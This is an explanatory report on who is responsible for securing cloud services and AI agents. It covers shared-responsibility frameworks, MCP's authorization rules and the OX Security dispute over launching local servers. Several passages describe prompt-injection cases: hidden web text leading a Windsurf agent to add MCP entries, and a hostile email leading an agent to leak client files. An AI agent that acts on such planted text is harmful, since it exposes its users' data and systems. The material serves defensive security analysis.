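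Microsoft would not contact the owners, so UpGuard's staff did. Reaching New York City's transport authority took two weeks. UpGuard filled in a complaint form, called the head office, wrote to a state agency and finally got the name of a city employee from a mutual friend. The city closed the list the day after its security team received the message. Microsoft, which had an account for every portal, could have written to all the owners at once.

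The exposed organisations bore most of the known consequences. Indiana had to investigate, notify the people affected and arrange for UpGuard to destroy its copy of the data. Indiana also accused UpGuard of improper access and of looking for business, which UpGuard denies. UpGuard does not mention anyone being fined.

Microsoft did change course, and by the end of July it had alerted its government customers. It also released a tool that finds lists open to anonymous visitors, and turned on table permissions by default for new portals. UpGuard agreed with Microsoft that the problem was not strictly a software vulnerability, but argued that a platform should respond to such a common mistake as it would to a vulnerability, by changing the product.

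### Snowflake, 2024

Snowflake's customers store large amounts of business data on its platform. In spring 2024, many had accounts that required only a username and password. Criminals bought these passwords or collected them with malware that copies saved logins from infected computers. A stolen password would not have been enough if the accounts had also required a second factor, such as a code from a phone.

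Mandiant, a Google-owned security company that helped with the investigation, said that it and Snowflake had notified about 165 "potentially exposed" organisations. This figure is widely reported as the number of victims, but a potentially exposed organisation did not necessarily lose data. CRN's *Snowflake Customers Hit With ‘Significant’ Data Theft In Attacks* quotes Mandiant's phrase, but also says that the criminals are suspected of stealing data from all 165. Claims Journal's *Snowflake to Close Probe into Cyberattack Targeting Clients* (2024) reported that the full extent of the theft was still unclear in mid-June. Nobody has published a list of who set up the accounts, so it is unknown whether any contractor was involved.

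Customers could check which of their users had no second factor, and so could Snowflake, because it processed every login. A thief who had logged in with a valid password was harder to detect. The US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency's *Snowflake Recommends Customers Take Steps to Prevent Unauthorized Access* (3 June 2024) passed on Snowflake's advice to search for unusual activity.

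Snowflake's security chief, Brad Jones, denied that a vulnerability, misconfiguration or breach of its platform had caused the thefts. ITPro's *Snowflake data breach claims spark war of words over culpability* (2024) describes the company as blaming customers who had not used two-factor login. Mandiant's findings support the denial. According to ETDA, a Thai government agency that profiles hacking groups, Mandiant traced every incident it handled in the campaign to stolen customer credentials.

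The denial leaves open whether Snowflake should have allowed password-only accounts for such valuable data. Snowflake's own staff had also left demonstration accounts without a second factor, as Jones acknowledged in a customer advisory quoted by TechTarget. An intruder entered those accounts with a former employee's credentials. Snowflake said the accounts held no sensitive data and were not connected to its main systems, which did require a second factor.

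Snowflake's customers and the people in their databases bore the losses. Ticketmaster and the bank Santander both confirmed attacks, which together exposed data on several hundred million people. ETDA's profile lists a news report that the hackers extorted $2.5 million from three unnamed victims.

ThreatDown, a security company's blog, reported that within weeks Snowflake was planning to require stronger controls. Snowflake (2024) then announced prompts for individual users to set up a second factor, a tool for checking who had done so, and a policy that let administrators require one from every user in an account. Before this policy existed, administrators who wanted to follow Snowflake's earlier advice needed another way to enforce it. Snowflake later made the second factor compulsory.

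That is stronger than a safe default, because a customer can turn a default off. It suits password logins well, since almost nobody gains more than a few seconds by leaving out the second factor. A compulsory limit on what a role may read would be much harder to write because the right limit, like the right scope for a token, differs from customer to customer.

### How much a default changes

All three providers eventually moved towards what CISA calls "secure by design", the principle that software makers should take responsibility for their customers' security and ship products that are safe without extra work. CISA's Snowflake alert still asked customers to search for malicious activity themselves. That is compatible with the principle, which guides the planning of future versions, because an alert is meant for whoever can act that week.

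The best measurements of whether this works come from Datadog, which sells monitoring and security software and regularly examines the cloud settings of thousands of its customers. Its *State of Cloud Security* (2024) found that 42% of AWS servers launched in the previous two weeks accepted only the safer metadata service, compared with 10% of those more than a year old.

Safer defaults probably explain much of that gap. Datadog also credits greater awareness of the problem, and the customers who launch the most servers may be more careful. Organisations also differed widely. In 2024, 22% required the safer service on none of their servers and 23% required it on all of them. A year later, about half of all servers required it, though older ones lagged behind (Tafani-Dereeper, 2025, *Key learnings from the 2025 State of Cloud Security study*).

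Results for file storage are mixed. Microsoft began blocking public access on new Azure storage accounts in November 2023. In Datadog's sample, the share of Azure storage containers open to the public fell from 5% to 2.6% within about a year. AWS had made the same change for new storage folders in April 2023, but the share of its folders open to the public hardly moved, from 1.5% to 1.48%.

The private default probably doesn't fully explain the drop in the Azure figure, although Datadog treats the drop as a success for the default. If 50 of 1,000 containers are public, every new container is private and nobody closes an old one, the public share falls to 2.6% only when the total reaches about 1,920. Either the number of containers nearly doubled in a year, or customers closed many old ones, or the sample changed. AWS's figure may have stayed flat because most of the remaining public folders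 are deliberately public (many hold images for websites) or because nobody has gone back to check them.

Unsafe defaults also persist. When a customer creates an AI service in Azure, Microsoft by default generates long-lived keys for it, which work until someone cancels them. Datadog's *State of Cloud Security* (2026) finds that 97% of Azure organisations keep this default. Amazon's comparable service, Bedrock, also offers long-lived keys, but only 17% of organisations using it have them. The two figures measure slightly different things, because a key that exists in Azure may never have been used, but a thief can use a forgotten key as easily as an active one. The Shenzhen programmer with the 12,000-yuan bill lost a similar key.

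The same is true of permissions. In 2024 a third of virtual machines on Google's cloud had sensitive access to their project because they used a default account with unrestricted scope. In AWS, 17.6% of servers had excessive access to data, such as the ability to read every storage folder in the account. Capital One's role had a similar flaw at the time of its breach five years earlier. About 10% of the connections that customers had set up for outside suppliers gave the supplier access to all the data in the account or a way to take the account over.

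Datadog's figures support the claim that most customers keep the setting they are given, whether or not it is safe. Like the counts of exposed OpenClaw machines, the figures do not measure how often anyone broke in, so a halving of open containers does not mean that thefts halved.

### What strict defaults break

Providers had a reason to move slowly. Some Power Apps lists are meant to be public, such as vaccination sites and free appointment times. Old programs may support only the first version of AWS's metadata service and stop working without it. AWS's *Transition to using Instance Metadata Service Version 2* warns that if a customer enforces the second version across an account, any new server configured to allow the first will fail to launch. Datadog Security Labs says the migration may take a lot of work for large organisations, and cites the workplace chat company Slack as an example.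 Requiring a second login factor also causes problems for automated jobs, because nobody is there to enter a code from a phone when a program logs in at night.

Vendors usually apply the strict setting only to new installations and let customers reopen what they need. Microsoft did this with Power Apps portals, and AWS did it with storage. A health department can still publish its list of clinics, but someone has to take a minute to decide to do so.

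Customers can also go on fearing that the change will break their software after the risk has passed. AWS gives them a counter that shows how often their software still uses the first version, so they can wait until it reaches zero before requiring the second. Datadog found in 2024 that 70% of servers had used only the second version in the previous two weeks, but just 32% required it. So about 38% of all servers, more than half of those still exposed, could probably have required it without breaking anything. The true share may be somewhat lower, because a two-week sample could miss a program that runs once a month.

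The old installations stay exposed, like the OpenClaw machines whose installers never came back. AWS's account-wide enforcement does not affect a server that already allows the first version. A warning and a deadline may be enough for a customer with an IT department. A reseller's former customer may not understand the warning, or may never receive it if the reseller registered the account under its own email address. The provider then has to either leave the customer exposed or risk breaking a working system.

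When the default breaks something, installers also have a reason to undo it, much as complaints about a "stupid" agent gave OpenClaw installers a reason to leave permissions wide. Providers can reduce this risk by offering a narrow exception, such as making one list public, so that nobody has to turn off protection for the whole portal. They can also display the exception where the customer will see it. Neither measure requires the provider to know what the customer's business does, so both avoid Schmidt's objection to doing more.

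## Shared-responsibility documents from cloud providers and AI labs

After the Capital One theft, AWS's security chief argued that only customers know how they intend to use the resources they control. Cloud providers build that argument into their shared responsibility models. Industry groups, governments and an AI lab have published comparable documents about agents. None of these documents defines a role for a business like the two-person reseller in the running example.

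### Amazon and Microsoft

AWS takes responsibility for security "of" the cloud and assigns security "in" the cloud to the customer. Roughly, AWS protects the machines and the services that run on them, and the customer decides who may use those services and for what. AWS applies the same division to its MCP server, which lets an agent operate a customer's AWS account. The server passes on the agent's requests under an identity that belongs to the customer, and that identity's permissions determine which requests succeed.

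Suppose the advice firm kept its client files on AWS, and the reseller gave the agent an identity that could read every folder. If a hostile email caused the agent to fetch the files, AWS would receive a valid request from an authorized identity, and the failure would be the customer's responsibility. That is reasonable, because AWS cannot know that the agent needs only names and review dates. But AWS addresses the customer as "you", which in this case covers both the reseller who chose the permissions and the firm that lost the files.

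Microsoft has a shared-responsibility document specifically for AI. It divides an AI system into a platform (the model and the machines that run it), an application (the software people use, with its plugins and data connections) and usage (who may use it, on what devices and with what training). Security duties generally fall on whoever performs the task. Under that rule, the reseller would be responsible for the token it created. But Microsoft describes only a customer and an AI provider, so the reseller's work would probably count as the customer's.

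The customer's share of responsibility depends on what it buys. For ready-made products such as Copilot, Microsoft accepts responsibility for running the whole application, including governing its plugins. A customer who builds an agent on Microsoft's Azure platform shares responsibility for the integration. Microsoft therefore recommends starting with ready-made products and building an agent only when they fall short.

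This is a good recommendation for the advice firm, and it is consistent with the cheapest-cost-avoider test, since one company can check a plugin for all its customers. But it only works if someone offers a ready-made plugin for the firm's database. Otherwise, the firm hires a reseller, who downloads a volunteer's free program, and the customer's side is again responsible for checking it.

### Where a reseller fits

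The *AI Controls Matrix* (2025) from the Cloud Security Alliance, a non-profit that publishes security standards, uses a longer list of roles: model providers, cloud providers, "orchestrated service providers", application providers and AI customers. The current version has 247 controls and comes with a 320-question self-assessment questionnaire, according to Bregkou's *AI Controls Matrix v1.1* (2026).

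The advice firm is clearly an AI customer, but the reseller is harder to classify. An application provider builds AI applications for end users, and an orchestrated service provider supplies a platform that integrates and governs models. The reseller did neither; it supplied two days' work. If it counted as an orchestrated service provider, the Cloud Security Alliance would expect it to run a key management system, monitor the service continuously, and put every release through automated security tests. The reseller cannot monitor the service because its two people worked for a fixed fee and have already left.

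If the reseller fits none of the roles, its work falls to the firm. The Cloud Security Alliance's *AICMv1.1 Implementation Guidelines for AI Customers (AIC)* (2026) recommend that customers read their providers' audit reports, track whether the providers fix what the auditors found, and evaluate the whole supply chain, including their providers' suppliers. The firm's supply chain includes a volunteer, who almost certainly has no audit report for the firm to read.

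A reseller could fill in the questionnaire itself and publish the answers in the Alliance's registry. Assuming, for illustration, five minutes per question, the 320 questions would take nearly 27 hours, longer than the whole installation. But some questions would not apply, and the reseller could reuse the answers for every customer.

The Coalition for Secure AI (CoSAI), an industry project under the standards body OASIS, comes closer to describing the reseller in its *AI Shared Responsibility Framework, V1.0* (2026). The framework's principle is that each component should have exactly one accountable party. It defines an "application developer" as anyone who integrates an AI model into a product or service, even without modifying the model. The application developer is accountable for plugins, data connections and the security of the integration. The customer's organisation is accountable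 for identity and access management.

CoSAI works through a case much like the advice firm's, in which a prompt injection gets past a chatbot's safeguards and exposes personal data from a connected database:

- The model provider answers for how easily the model gives in, and for documenting its known weaknesses.
- The cloud or platform provider answers for isolating one customer's systems from another's.
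- The application developer answers for filtering inputs and for the access controls that should have kept the chatbot away from the data.
- The organisation that deployed the chatbot answers for classifying its data, deciding what the chatbot may reach and having a plan for incidents.

This would suit the advice firm quite well. The advisers can tell the reseller that the agent needs only names and review dates, and the reseller can create a token limited to those fields.

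CoSAI's roles don't fit the running example neatly, because the lab wrote the desktop application and so counts as an application developer alongside the reseller. CoSAI also follows a management convention in which the "responsible" party does the work and the "accountable" party answers for it. For integration security, it makes the application developer accountable and the customer's organisation responsible. Taken literally, this means the advisers would secure the connection and the reseller would answer for the result.

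Accountability also depends on how independently the agent acts. If a person starts or approves every operation, CoSAI holds the user accountable. If the agent carries out whole plans after approval, or works under supervision within set limits, most of the accountability moves to the application developer. The reseller chooses those settings, so it could make the advisers accountable by having the agent request approval for every operation, but they would soon approve requests without reading them. For the most autonomous agents, CoSAI departs from its own principle by having two parties share accountability.

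CoSAI evidently wrote its plan for larger organisations. The plan starts with 30 days of assessment and 90 days of implementation, and calls for a committee with an executive sponsor and five leads. Unless people held more than one role, the committee would need six of the firm's nine staff. CoSAI also lists the minimum evidence that buyers should demand from several types of vendor, such as model providers and cloud platforms, but the list has no entry for application developers, the role that best describes the reseller.

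The Frontier Model Forum is an industry body founded by Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI. Its *Emerging Security Practices for AI Agents* leaves much of the practical work to "deployers", who serve agents to users. They can run the agent in an isolated environment, apply least privilege, monitor its behaviour and, "where appropriate", keep logs. The reseller set up the agent and the firm provides it to its advisers, so either could be the deployer. The Forum also lists tool and harness providers among the parties that share responsibility, but its description of their role contains no duties.

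The Frontier Model Forum passes on a proposed rule that no agent should ever be able to read private data, take in text from strangers and send messages to the outside world all at once. The rule would help regardless of who the deployer is, because an agent is most dangerous when it has all three abilities, as the advisers' agent does. The reseller could, for instance, let the agent send email only to approved addresses, though this would be less convenient.

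Governments have divided the work differently. *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (ASD's ACSC, 2026) is joint guidance for developers, vendors and operators from cyber security agencies in Australia, the United States, Canada, New Zealand and the United Kingdom. The NSA (2026) announced it on 30 April 2026. Under this guidance, developers and vendors should restrict agents to an approved list of tools and versions, while vendors and operators should limit privileges, keep logs and require a person's approval for high-impact actions. The reseller is arguably a vendor because it sells agents, and an operator for as long as it keeps its login.

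Some of the agencies' advice would work well in a small office, such as replacing long-lived keys with credentials that expire when the job is done. If the database vendor offered such credentials, the reseller's old tokens would stop working without anyone having to remember to revoke them. The agencies also describe a hypothetical organisation that checks a purchasing agent's permissions only when it installs the agent. An attacker later takes over a minor tool, gains the agent's access to email and finance systems, and approves payments without setting off an alert.

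The broadest recommendation from ASD's ACSC and its partners is that organisations use agents only for low-risk tasks that do not involve sensitive data. This is harder to reconcile with the reseller's business, because a firm that followed it would cancel a job that has an agent search clients' pension records.

### What the labs take on

In an April 2026 post, Anthropic described an agent as four components: the model, the harness (which Anthropic defines narrowly as the instructions and guardrails the model works under), the tools, and the environment in which the agent runs. A weakness in any one can undermine the others. For example, an attacker can exploit a well-trained model through a tool with too much access. Anthropic writes that security depends on choices by every party, but it does not assign an owner to each component the way a shared responsibility model would.

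In the running example, the lab trained the model. The lab and the reseller both contributed to the harness, the reseller by writing standing instructions. The volunteer and the database vendor wrote the tools, and the environment is the firm's office computer. Anthropic asks its customers to think carefully about which tools, data, permissions and environments they give an agent. The firm may pay for the subscription, but the reseller made nearly all of those choices.

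The model has an obvious owner, but outsiders cannot easily judge how well the owner has secured it. Anthropic acknowledges that no rigorous standard exists for comparing how well agents resist prompt injection. Companies test their own products by their own methods, and nobody independently verifies the results. Resellers therefore have little evidence for choosing the most resistant model.

*Zero risk isn't the job* (Clinton, 2026), by Anthropic's deputy security chief, gives a more practical account of the controls in Claude Cowork, Anthropic's agent for office tasks. An administrator decides which connectors (links to outside tools) the organisation may use, and each user then authorises their own account. In the Enterprise version, administrators can also remove individual actions, for example letting the agent draft emails but not send them. That setting would have stopped the advisers'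 agent from emailing bank details to a stranger. A single switch turns off connectors for everyone, even mid-session.

These controls are designed for a customer with an administrator and a security team, whose investigation system is meant to receive the agent's activity records. The advice firm has neither. Its reseller probably acted as administrator during the installation, and if it never handed over the administrator account, a contractor who has left still controls whether the connectors can be turned off. Turning them off also would not cancel the token.

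Clinton considers accountability clear when employees use an agent on their own laptops. They answer for the outcome, as they would for anything else they did with their login. He considers it ambiguous when an agent acts with someone's authority in systems that the person is not watching. The advisers cannot see what happens inside the database, so every query their agent makes is an ambiguous case.

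He also describes how Anthropic's own incident-response agent changed after the company moved it to a newer model in November 2025, leaving its tools, permissions and instructions the same. During an incident, the agent found the cause of the fault before any human had arrived and asked another agent, which could write code, to prepare a fix. A person reviewed the fix before it went live. Clinton concludes that builders should limit what an agent can access and do, rather than rely on the limits of today's model. Labs keep releasing new models after a reseller has left, so permissions that seemed harmless at installation may need another review a year later.

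### Tools that nobody vetted

The Frontier Model Forum says some labs check third-party tools before listing them in a directory, but let customers add unlisted ones. The Forum suggests testing unlisted tools in an isolated environment before giving them real data, but doesn't say who should do this. The volunteer's database program is an unlisted tool. The reseller may know how to test it but has no instruction to, and the advisers may not know that a directory exists.

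CoSAI classes Anthropic's Claude, OpenAI's ChatGPT and Google's Gemini as fully managed applications, in which the provider handles plugins and safety systems and the customer handles configuration. This split fits the plugins a lab supplies reasonably well, but not the volunteer's program, which no lab wrote and the customer did not configure.

Labs may also interpret their duties narrowly. Security Boulevard's *We Need a Shared Responsibility Model for AI* is an opinion piece by someone at a security company whose researchers reported flaws in several AI tools. It says the vendors almost always replied that prompt injection, browser weaknesses and user error were outside the scope of their security programmes. The article does not name the vendors, so readers cannot check their side of the story. Under the model it proposes, vendors would have to enforce permissions and isolation, but customers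 would still have to vet the extensions they install.

AgenFleet, a small platform that hosts agents for businesses, is much more explicit than the labs. Its *Shared Responsibility Model* states that the company does not audit or warrant the third-party tools customers connect. Customers must vet those tools, set each agent's permissions and decide what data to expose. If an MCP server returns malicious data, the server's provider and the customer are responsible. AgenFleet does take on several duties that a small customer would struggle with. It encrypts stored keys, logs what the agents do, updates its own software and separates customers from one another.

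The boundary is less clear for OpenClaw, which AgenFleet uses to run its customers' agents. AgenFleet assigns responsibility for OpenClaw's security and updates to OpenClaw's maintainers and "the party deploying and configuring it". The customer configures the agent, but AgenFleet runs the machines that OpenClaw is installed on. If OpenClaw needed an urgent fix, a customer could reasonably expect AgenFleet to install it, but AgenFleet could cite this passage and disagree.

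None of these documents requires a reseller to pass a security check before selling an installation. The Cloud Security Alliance's questionnaire is voluntary, so a reseller who ignores it can advertise the same service as one who spends 27 hours answering it.

### The nine duties compared

The table applies the documents to the nine duties in the running example. It omits the Cloud Security Alliance's matrix because the result would depend on the reseller's role. "Either" means a document uses a term such as "deployer" or "operator" that could describe the reseller or the firm, or that the documents disagree. "Nobody" means none of the documents clearly assigns the duty to anyone in this situation.

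| Duty | Who receives it | In the running example |
|---|---|---|
| Model's resistance to hostile text | Model provider (CoSAI); developer (Frontier Model Forum) | The lab |
| Safe defaults | Developers, vendors and operators (ASD's ACSC) | Either, or the lab |
| Vetting of tools | Application developer (CoSAI); developers and vendors (ASD's ACSC); client (AgenFleet) | Either |
| Login and network exposure | Customer (AWS); customer's organisation, for identity and access (CoSAI) | The firm |
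| Scope and storage of tokens | Deployer, for least privilege (Frontier Model Forum); client for permissions, platform for storage (AgenFleet) | Either |
| Approval of actions | Designers or operators (ASD's ACSC); developer builds the controls, organisation sets the policy (CoSAI) | Either |
| Updates | Platform, for its own software (AgenFleet) | Nobody, for the volunteer's program |
| Logs and notice of incidents | Deployer (Frontier Model Forum); vendors and operators (ASD's ACSC) | Either |
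| Removal of access | Client, for accounts on the platform (AgenFleet) | Nobody, for the reseller's login and tokens |

The lab is clearly responsible only for the model, which no one else could change. The firm is responsible for login and network exposure, although only the reseller knows how it set up the server. The two duties in the "nobody" rows arise mostly after installation. The documents tend to be written as if whoever is in charge of a system on the first day will still be there later.

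### Clear expectations and missing skills

CoSAI makes the best case for writing these documents. It argues that if the parties have already agreed who is responsible for what, each can start repairing its own part after an incident. Otherwise, the model provider blames the configuration, the cloud provider blames its tenant, the application team blames the model, and nobody repairs anything. CoSAI also expects the documents to help vendors close sales faster and spend less on support, though it offers no measurements.

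Even a disclaimer can help. A business that reads AgenFleet's page before signing up learns that nobody at the company will check its MCP servers, so it can look for help or choose another product. The two-person reseller has no such page for its customers.

However, assigning responsibilities in a document does not give customers the skills to carry them out. SoftwareOne (2026), itself a large software reseller, argues that the division works in cloud computing because enterprises understand their share and have built up the staff and policies to handle it. It urges caution about Microsoft's approach to Agent 365, a product for governing agents, in which the platform supplies the controls and the customer configures them and is responsible for the outcomes. A large company can hire someone to do that work. The advice firm hired the reseller to do it, but the documents assign much of it back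 to the firm.

Putting a duty in writing does little to change behaviour. Customers of Azure's AI services are responsible for their own keys, but Datadog found that nearly all of them keep the long-lived keys that Microsoft generates by default.

The providers' incentives make this worse, because a company that writes its own division of duties can assign itself the tasks it already performs and leave the rest to the customer. It is then like the injurer in Calabresi and Hirschoff's example, who counts on the victim to take the precautions. CoSAI and the government agencies have less reason to favour one provider, and they ask more of developers and vendors, but they can't make anyone comply. CoSAI leaves it to regulators and contracts to set penalties and compensation, and a nine-person firm's contract with its reseller is unlikely to mention either.

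Naming the installer as a separate party would remove much of the ambiguity. Microsoft's rule that duties fall on whoever performs the task already supports this, and the advice firm could apply it without waiting for a revised framework. Before paying the invoice, the firm could ask the reseller to write one name beside each of the nine duties and set a date for handing over the administrator account and cancelling the tokens. The advisers would then know whom to ask whether a token's permissions were narrow enough, though they still could not judge that themselves.

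## The Model Context Protocol's security rules and the dispute over local launching

The maintainers of the Model Context Protocol (MCP) also divide up security duties, but through the wording of a technical specification. Developers have to follow rules marked "MUST" to comply with the protocol. They can set aside advice marked "SHOULD" for a good reason, and can choose whether to do anything marked "MAY" or "OPTIONAL". The maintainers test the official development kits against the specification, but a volunteer can publish an MCP server without any testing.

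### What the maintainers require

Login is optional under Model Context Protocol's *Authorization* (2026), so a server may answer anyone who can reach it. For developers of remote servers who want to check callers, the maintainers recommend OAuth 2.1, a standard that lets a person give one program access to an account at another without sharing a password. They tell developers of local servers not to use these rules and to take credentials from the environment, meaning values that the computer passes to a program when it starts. The volunteer's database program in the running example is local, so the specification's login rules do not apply to it, and the safety of the reseller's token depends on where the reseller put it.

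A server that uses OAuth must accept only tokens meant for that server and must never pass them on to another service. Otherwise, someone who stole a token for a calendar tool might be able to open a client database with it. Hosts and servers must also store tokens securely, according to the Model Context Protocol's *Authorization Security Considerations* (2026), but the maintainers only recommend that access tokens expire quickly.

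How much access a token gives is harder to regulate. The maintainers want a host to request only the permissions it needs, but a general-purpose application often cannot know which ones those are. The host should therefore request the permissions the server specifies for a task or, if it specifies none, every permission on the server's published list. In the Model Context Protocol's *Security Best Practices*, the maintainers defend this fallback on the grounds that the user can settle the right permissions at the consent screen. They also call publishing every possible permission a common mistake. In practice, the token will be narrow only if the server's author kept the list short or the person at the consent screen, who on installation day is the reseller, cut it down.

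The consent requirement has a similar weakness. *From TCP/IP to MCP* (Bucknall, Byrley and Hammond, 2026) quotes a rule that users must "explicitly consent to and understand all data access and operations". An adviser who consents to a database query is unlikely to understand it.

The maintainers acknowledge that "MCP itself cannot enforce these security principles at the protocol level". *Model Context Protocol (MCP)* (2026), an information sheet from the US National Security Agency, quotes that sentence in its criticism of weak approval procedures. The limitation is real because a server cannot tell from a request whether anyone approved it.

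### From no login rules to the July 2026 version

The first version of the protocol, from November 2024, had no login rules. Dhamsania (2026), in *MCP has tightened its authentication rules four times*, describes what the maintainers added later. They adopted OAuth in March 2025. In June 2025 they required hosts to name the server they wanted a token for, so that a malicious server could not obtain tokens for other services. In November 2025 they recommended a new way for applications to identify themselves to login systems.

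They made that last change because the old method, Dynamic Client Registration, had worked badly. It has an application register itself automatically with a login system it has not used before, which required expertise that many server developers lacked. Bucknall and colleagues cite a study of remote servers with login in which 96.6% of those tested had a flaw in this process, such as one that let attackers intercept login codes. Under the new method, the application gives a web address where its maker publishes its details. The July 2026 version deprecates the old method but keeps it for login systems that do not support the new one.

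The July version also addresses mix-up attacks, in which an application deals with several login systems and a malicious one tries to make the application hand over a code that came from an honest one. The application must now check the sender's name on any reply that includes one. Login systems only "should" include the name, although the maintainers expect to make it compulsory later. *Authorization in MCP 2026-07-28* (Tabata, 2026), published by the protocol's parent foundation, describes the six login changes in this version as clarifications of established practice. Large companies already have staff who know that practice. Dhamsania warns that servers from MCP's first year probably still rely on assumptions that the maintainers have since abandoned, and nobody has to update a free program that a volunteer wrote in early 2025.

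### New duties for developers

Before July 2026, a remote server could give each connection a session identifier, which the host repeated with every request. The maintainers removed sessions so that any copy of a server can answer any request, which makes large services easier to run. According to the release candidate announcement (Model Context Protocol, 2026), a server that has to remember something, such as a shopping basket, can issue its own reference number, which the model passes back with later requests.

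Zavodchik, Fogel and Meiri, in *The New MCP Specification*, an analysis from the internet security company Akamai, welcome the end of sessions because attackers could steal session identifiers and impersonate users. They also approve of a rule that stops servers from sending users unsolicited requests. But if a developer numbers users' baskets 1, 2, 3, an attacker can guess another user's number. The maintainers say that a server must not treat possession of the number as proof of identity. They recommend random numbers tied to the logged-in user, but leave the developer to implement this.

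A reseller's risk depends on how it set up the server. The advice firm's database server runs on an office computer for one customer, so there is no other customer's number to guess. A reseller that runs one remote server for ten customers to save money could expose all ten with a single mistake of this kind.

Zavodchik and colleagues list several other duties for developers:

- Do not trust the descriptive labels that a calling application attaches to its own requests, since a caller can label itself an administrator.
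- Keep passwords and personal data out of the request headers, which intermediate machines can read and log.
- Limit background tasks, because a caller can start an expensive one and disconnect.
- Clean the content of the interactive panels that servers can now display inside a host, so that an attacker cannot plant a fake form there.

Akamai slightly overstates the case when it concludes that building these protections is now entirely up to developers, because the protocol's maintainers did write rules for some of them. For background tasks, the maintainers turned earlier advice about checking the caller's identity into a requirement, as the security company Mindgard points out. Developers still have to do the work, and Akamai sells products to companies that want help with it.

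The July version also deprecates MCP's logging feature. Model Context Protocol's *Key Changes* (2026) directs developers to general-purpose logging tools instead. This may suit a company that already uses such tools, but a small reseller has another tool to choose and install.

### Who governs the protocol

Anthropic gave MCP to the Agentic AI Foundation, part of the Linux Foundation, in December 2025. Two lead maintainers have "ultimate authority" over the protocol and hold lifetime appointments reserved for the project's founders. Six core maintainers decide its technical direction. Below them are maintainers, members and contributors, and anyone can contribute.

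The foundation's governing board controls the budget and considers new projects. Eight "platinum" members, the most the charter allows, appoint one representative each: Anthropic, AWS, Block, Bloomberg, Cloudflare, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI. The "gold" members share one representative, and "silver" and "associate" members have none. Bucknall and colleagues compare this with two other Linux Foundation projects, both of which give silver members some seats.

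They also contrast it with the Internet Engineering Task Force, which maintains most of the internet's protocols. Ten randomly selected participants choose the task force's leaders, and participants can petition to remove one. The difference is smaller in practice, because companies pay many of the participants. But neither resellers nor their customers have a representative on MCP's board, although they will suffer much of the harm if the protocol's defaults are poor. They can still propose changes, and MCP has a Security Interest Group whose scope includes isolating local servers, though a two-person firm is unlikely to have time for its meetings.

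### How a host starts a local server

A host connects to a remote server over the network, but it has to start a local server itself. For each local server, the host's settings name a program to run and any arguments (extra instructions) for it. The official development kits use the operating system to run the program, then exchange messages with it through its standard input and output, a method called stdio.

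In the running example, the reseller wrote an entry that runs the volunteer's program. The kit would run any other program the same way. If the program is not an MCP server, the kit reports an error only after the program has run, usually with the same access to files and passwords as the host.

Starting programs from a product's settings is harmless as long as only trusted people can change those settings. According to Cantina, a security company, an attack requires three conditions: the product starts programs from its settings, someone untrusted can influence those settings, and the resulting program has access worth abusing. Most desktop agents meet the first and third conditions in normal use, so their safety depends on preventing untrusted people from influencing the settings.

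### What OX Security found

In April 2026, OX Security, which sells software for finding flaws in code, reported that many products had failed to do this. OX Security's *The Mother of All AI Supply Chains* covers more than thirty reports to developers and successful tests on six live platforms. The products failed in different ways:

- LangFlow, an IBM-owned tool, let visitors change its MCP settings without logging in. Its designers meant it to run locally, but OX Security found more than 915 installations that were reachable from the internet.
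- Letta, a platform for agents with long-term memory, offered only remote connections on its settings page. The company's servers nevertheless accepted local ones from logged-in users, and so ran programs of OX's choosing.
- Windsurf, a code editor, let its agent edit the MCP settings file. Hidden text on a web page could make the agent add an entry, which then ran without the user's approval.

OX listed ten affected products in a table and marked three as patched. Its tests were demonstrations by researchers. It is unknown who set up the 915 LangFlow installations. A reseller could have built some of them for customers, but there is no evidence either way.

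OX's headline figures, 150 million downloads and up to 200,000 vulnerable servers, are estimates of exposure, not counts of break-ins. The download figure is close to the sum of three totals in flyingpenguin's *Ox Security Report*, a blog post: 73 million for the official Python kit, 57 million for LiteLLM and 22 million for FastMCP. LiteLLM and FastMCP both depend on the official kit, so one installation can count more than once. Using Shodan, a search engine for internet-connected machines, OX found 7,374 public servers, about 4% of the 200,000.

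OX asked Anthropic to change the official kits, but sources disagree about when. Tech Newsday's *Researchers warn Anthropic protocol flaw could expose up to 200,000 servers* (2026) dates the first approach to November 2025, before the foundation took over the protocol, while flyingpenguin gives 7 January 2026. Anthropic declined, and flyingpenguin quotes its reply as "we believe that this design does represent a secure default". VentureBeat's *200,000 MCP servers expose a command execution flaw* notes that OX relayed this wording, and that the only word Anthropic itself had put on the record was "expected".

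### The argument for checking in the host

Anthropic's argument starts from the purpose of a launcher, which is to run programs. People write new MCP servers every day in many programming languages, so a launcher that ran only familiar programs would be of little use. OX could accept this premise, since it also wants local servers to work.

The next premise is that the library cannot distinguish a good command from a bad one, because it receives the same text whether the reseller or a stranger typed it. The host's developer knows where the text came from, having built the form or file that supplied it. Responsibility should therefore lie with the host's developer, just as a website's author, not the maker of the database software, decides what visitors may ask the database to do. LangChain, whose software passes commands to the official kit, took the same position when OX contacted it, calling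 input checking "the responsibility of the application author".

Smimite, in *The 'mother of all AI supply chains' advisory*, supports this view after examining an MCP server that ships with the compliance software CISO Assistant. The server never starts other servers, so OX's finding could not affect it. Smimite notes that the affected products are all hosts or similar software, and that calling the flaw "the core of MCP" is "a little generous". Smimite also points out that OX's list leaves out the part of the official Python kit that developers use to write servers. This is weaker evidence than it seems, because OX's complaint concerns a different part of the kit, which hosts use to launch servers. Smimite's main point still holds, because the launching code does harm only when a host passes it untrusted text.

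A fix to Cursor, another code editor, also supports the argument. Cursor had a flaw that let a misled agent add a server to the editor's settings. According to Cantina, the fix was to stop the agent from changing the settings files without approval. Cursor's developers could do this without any change to MCP.

The last premise is that filtering would not work anyway, because a filter would either break local launching or push the harmful instruction one layer down, into something the filter permits. VentureBeat describes this as Anthropic's strongest technical point.

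### The argument for a safer library

OX bases its argument on what developers do in practice. The official kits accept any command and give no warning, so a developer who connects them to a web form may not realise that the form can now run programs. OX found the same mistake in products from many unrelated teams, including one owned by IBM. Nearly every tested server had also handled Dynamic Client Registration incorrectly, which makes OX's premise more credible.

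The case for a central repair is then the same as in the example of the 5,000 resellers. Separate repairs can be slow. LangFlow's maintainers took from 11 January to 18 March 2026 just to acknowledge OX's report directly. A change to the official kits would reach every product built on them, but only once that product was updated, although OX claims it would happen "instantly".

OX's best evidence that individual teams cannot be relied on is Flowise, a platform whose developers knew about the danger. They permitted only certain programs and removed special characters from user input. OX bypassed these controls in a single step because one of the permitted programs can run other commands. A reseller who has never heard of the danger will probably do worse than Flowise's developers did.

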